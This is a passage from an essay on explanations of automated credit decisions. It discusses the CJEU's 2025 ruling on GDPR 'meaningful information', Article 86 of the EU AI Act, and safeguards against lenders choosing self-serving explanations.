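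Bordt and colleagues add that if we are unwilling to give a company any discretion, we should forbid opaque models and favour interpretable ones. Rudin's proposal to use simple models would help, but only if the company also discloses them. The lender's rule is very simple, but the applicant can still be misled if she sees only one consequence of it.

### What does European law require?

Legislators and courts can decide whose purposes count. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people affected by certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what this phrase means. The court partly did so on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22.

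An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good. One Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her meaningful information, and another asked the CJEU what the company had to do to comply.

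According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely giving her an algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

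The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a plausible explanation that does not match the model. The judgment would also help the applicant in the example more than the lender's convenient answer does, because the lender would have to tell her that it used her payment record. Giving her the formula alone would not satisfy the lender's duty. But the court did not prescribe a method, so a lender that has to mention a change in the data can still choose between one fewer missed payment and 15,000 euros more income.

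The judgment also requires a company that believes the information contains trade secrets to give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and it applies when a decision that relies on one of them seriously affects someone. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

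According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX (Agent Liability EU, *EU AI Act Article 86*), so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is less clear how far applicants can already rely on Article 86.

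### Safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is for the lender to commit to a method, a comparison group and the other settings before it knows which applicants will complain. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) proposes something similar for legal duties. Lawyers and engineers first translate the duties into properties that an explanation must have and set a fixed minimum for each. The engineers then choose a method that meets those minimums.

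This stops the lender from picking a different story for each applicant, but the lender could still commit to a method that suits it, such as always naming the increase in income the applicant would need. A regulator should therefore approve the method or set the minimum an explanation must contain. Here, a reasonable minimum would be the figures on file, how each affected the score, and a change the applicant could realistically make. These serve different purposes, so the lender should have to give all three.

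Applicants should also be able to ask their own questions. The lender could let them enter different figures and see the result. Our applicant would then discover that she would have got the loan with one missed payment. However, people might reconstruct the rule after enough attempts and learn how to exploit it. A lender with a legitimate reason to limit such queries could instead give the regulator full access, through the kind of arrangement the CJEU described for trade secrets. The regulator could then check a random sample of explanations against the model.

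A fixed method will sometimes explain an unusual case poorly. The lender could be allowed to add a second explanation, provided it still gives the standard one and records why it added another. Vermeire and colleagues' advice to document the choice of method is also useful, since a regulator can only challenge reasons that somebody has written down.

Even after fixing its XAI method, a lender can still choose a model because of the explanations it will produce. If two models are equally accurate, the lender has an incentive to deploy the one that relies less visibly on something applicants might object to. The regulator would need a record of which models the lender considered and why it rejected the others.
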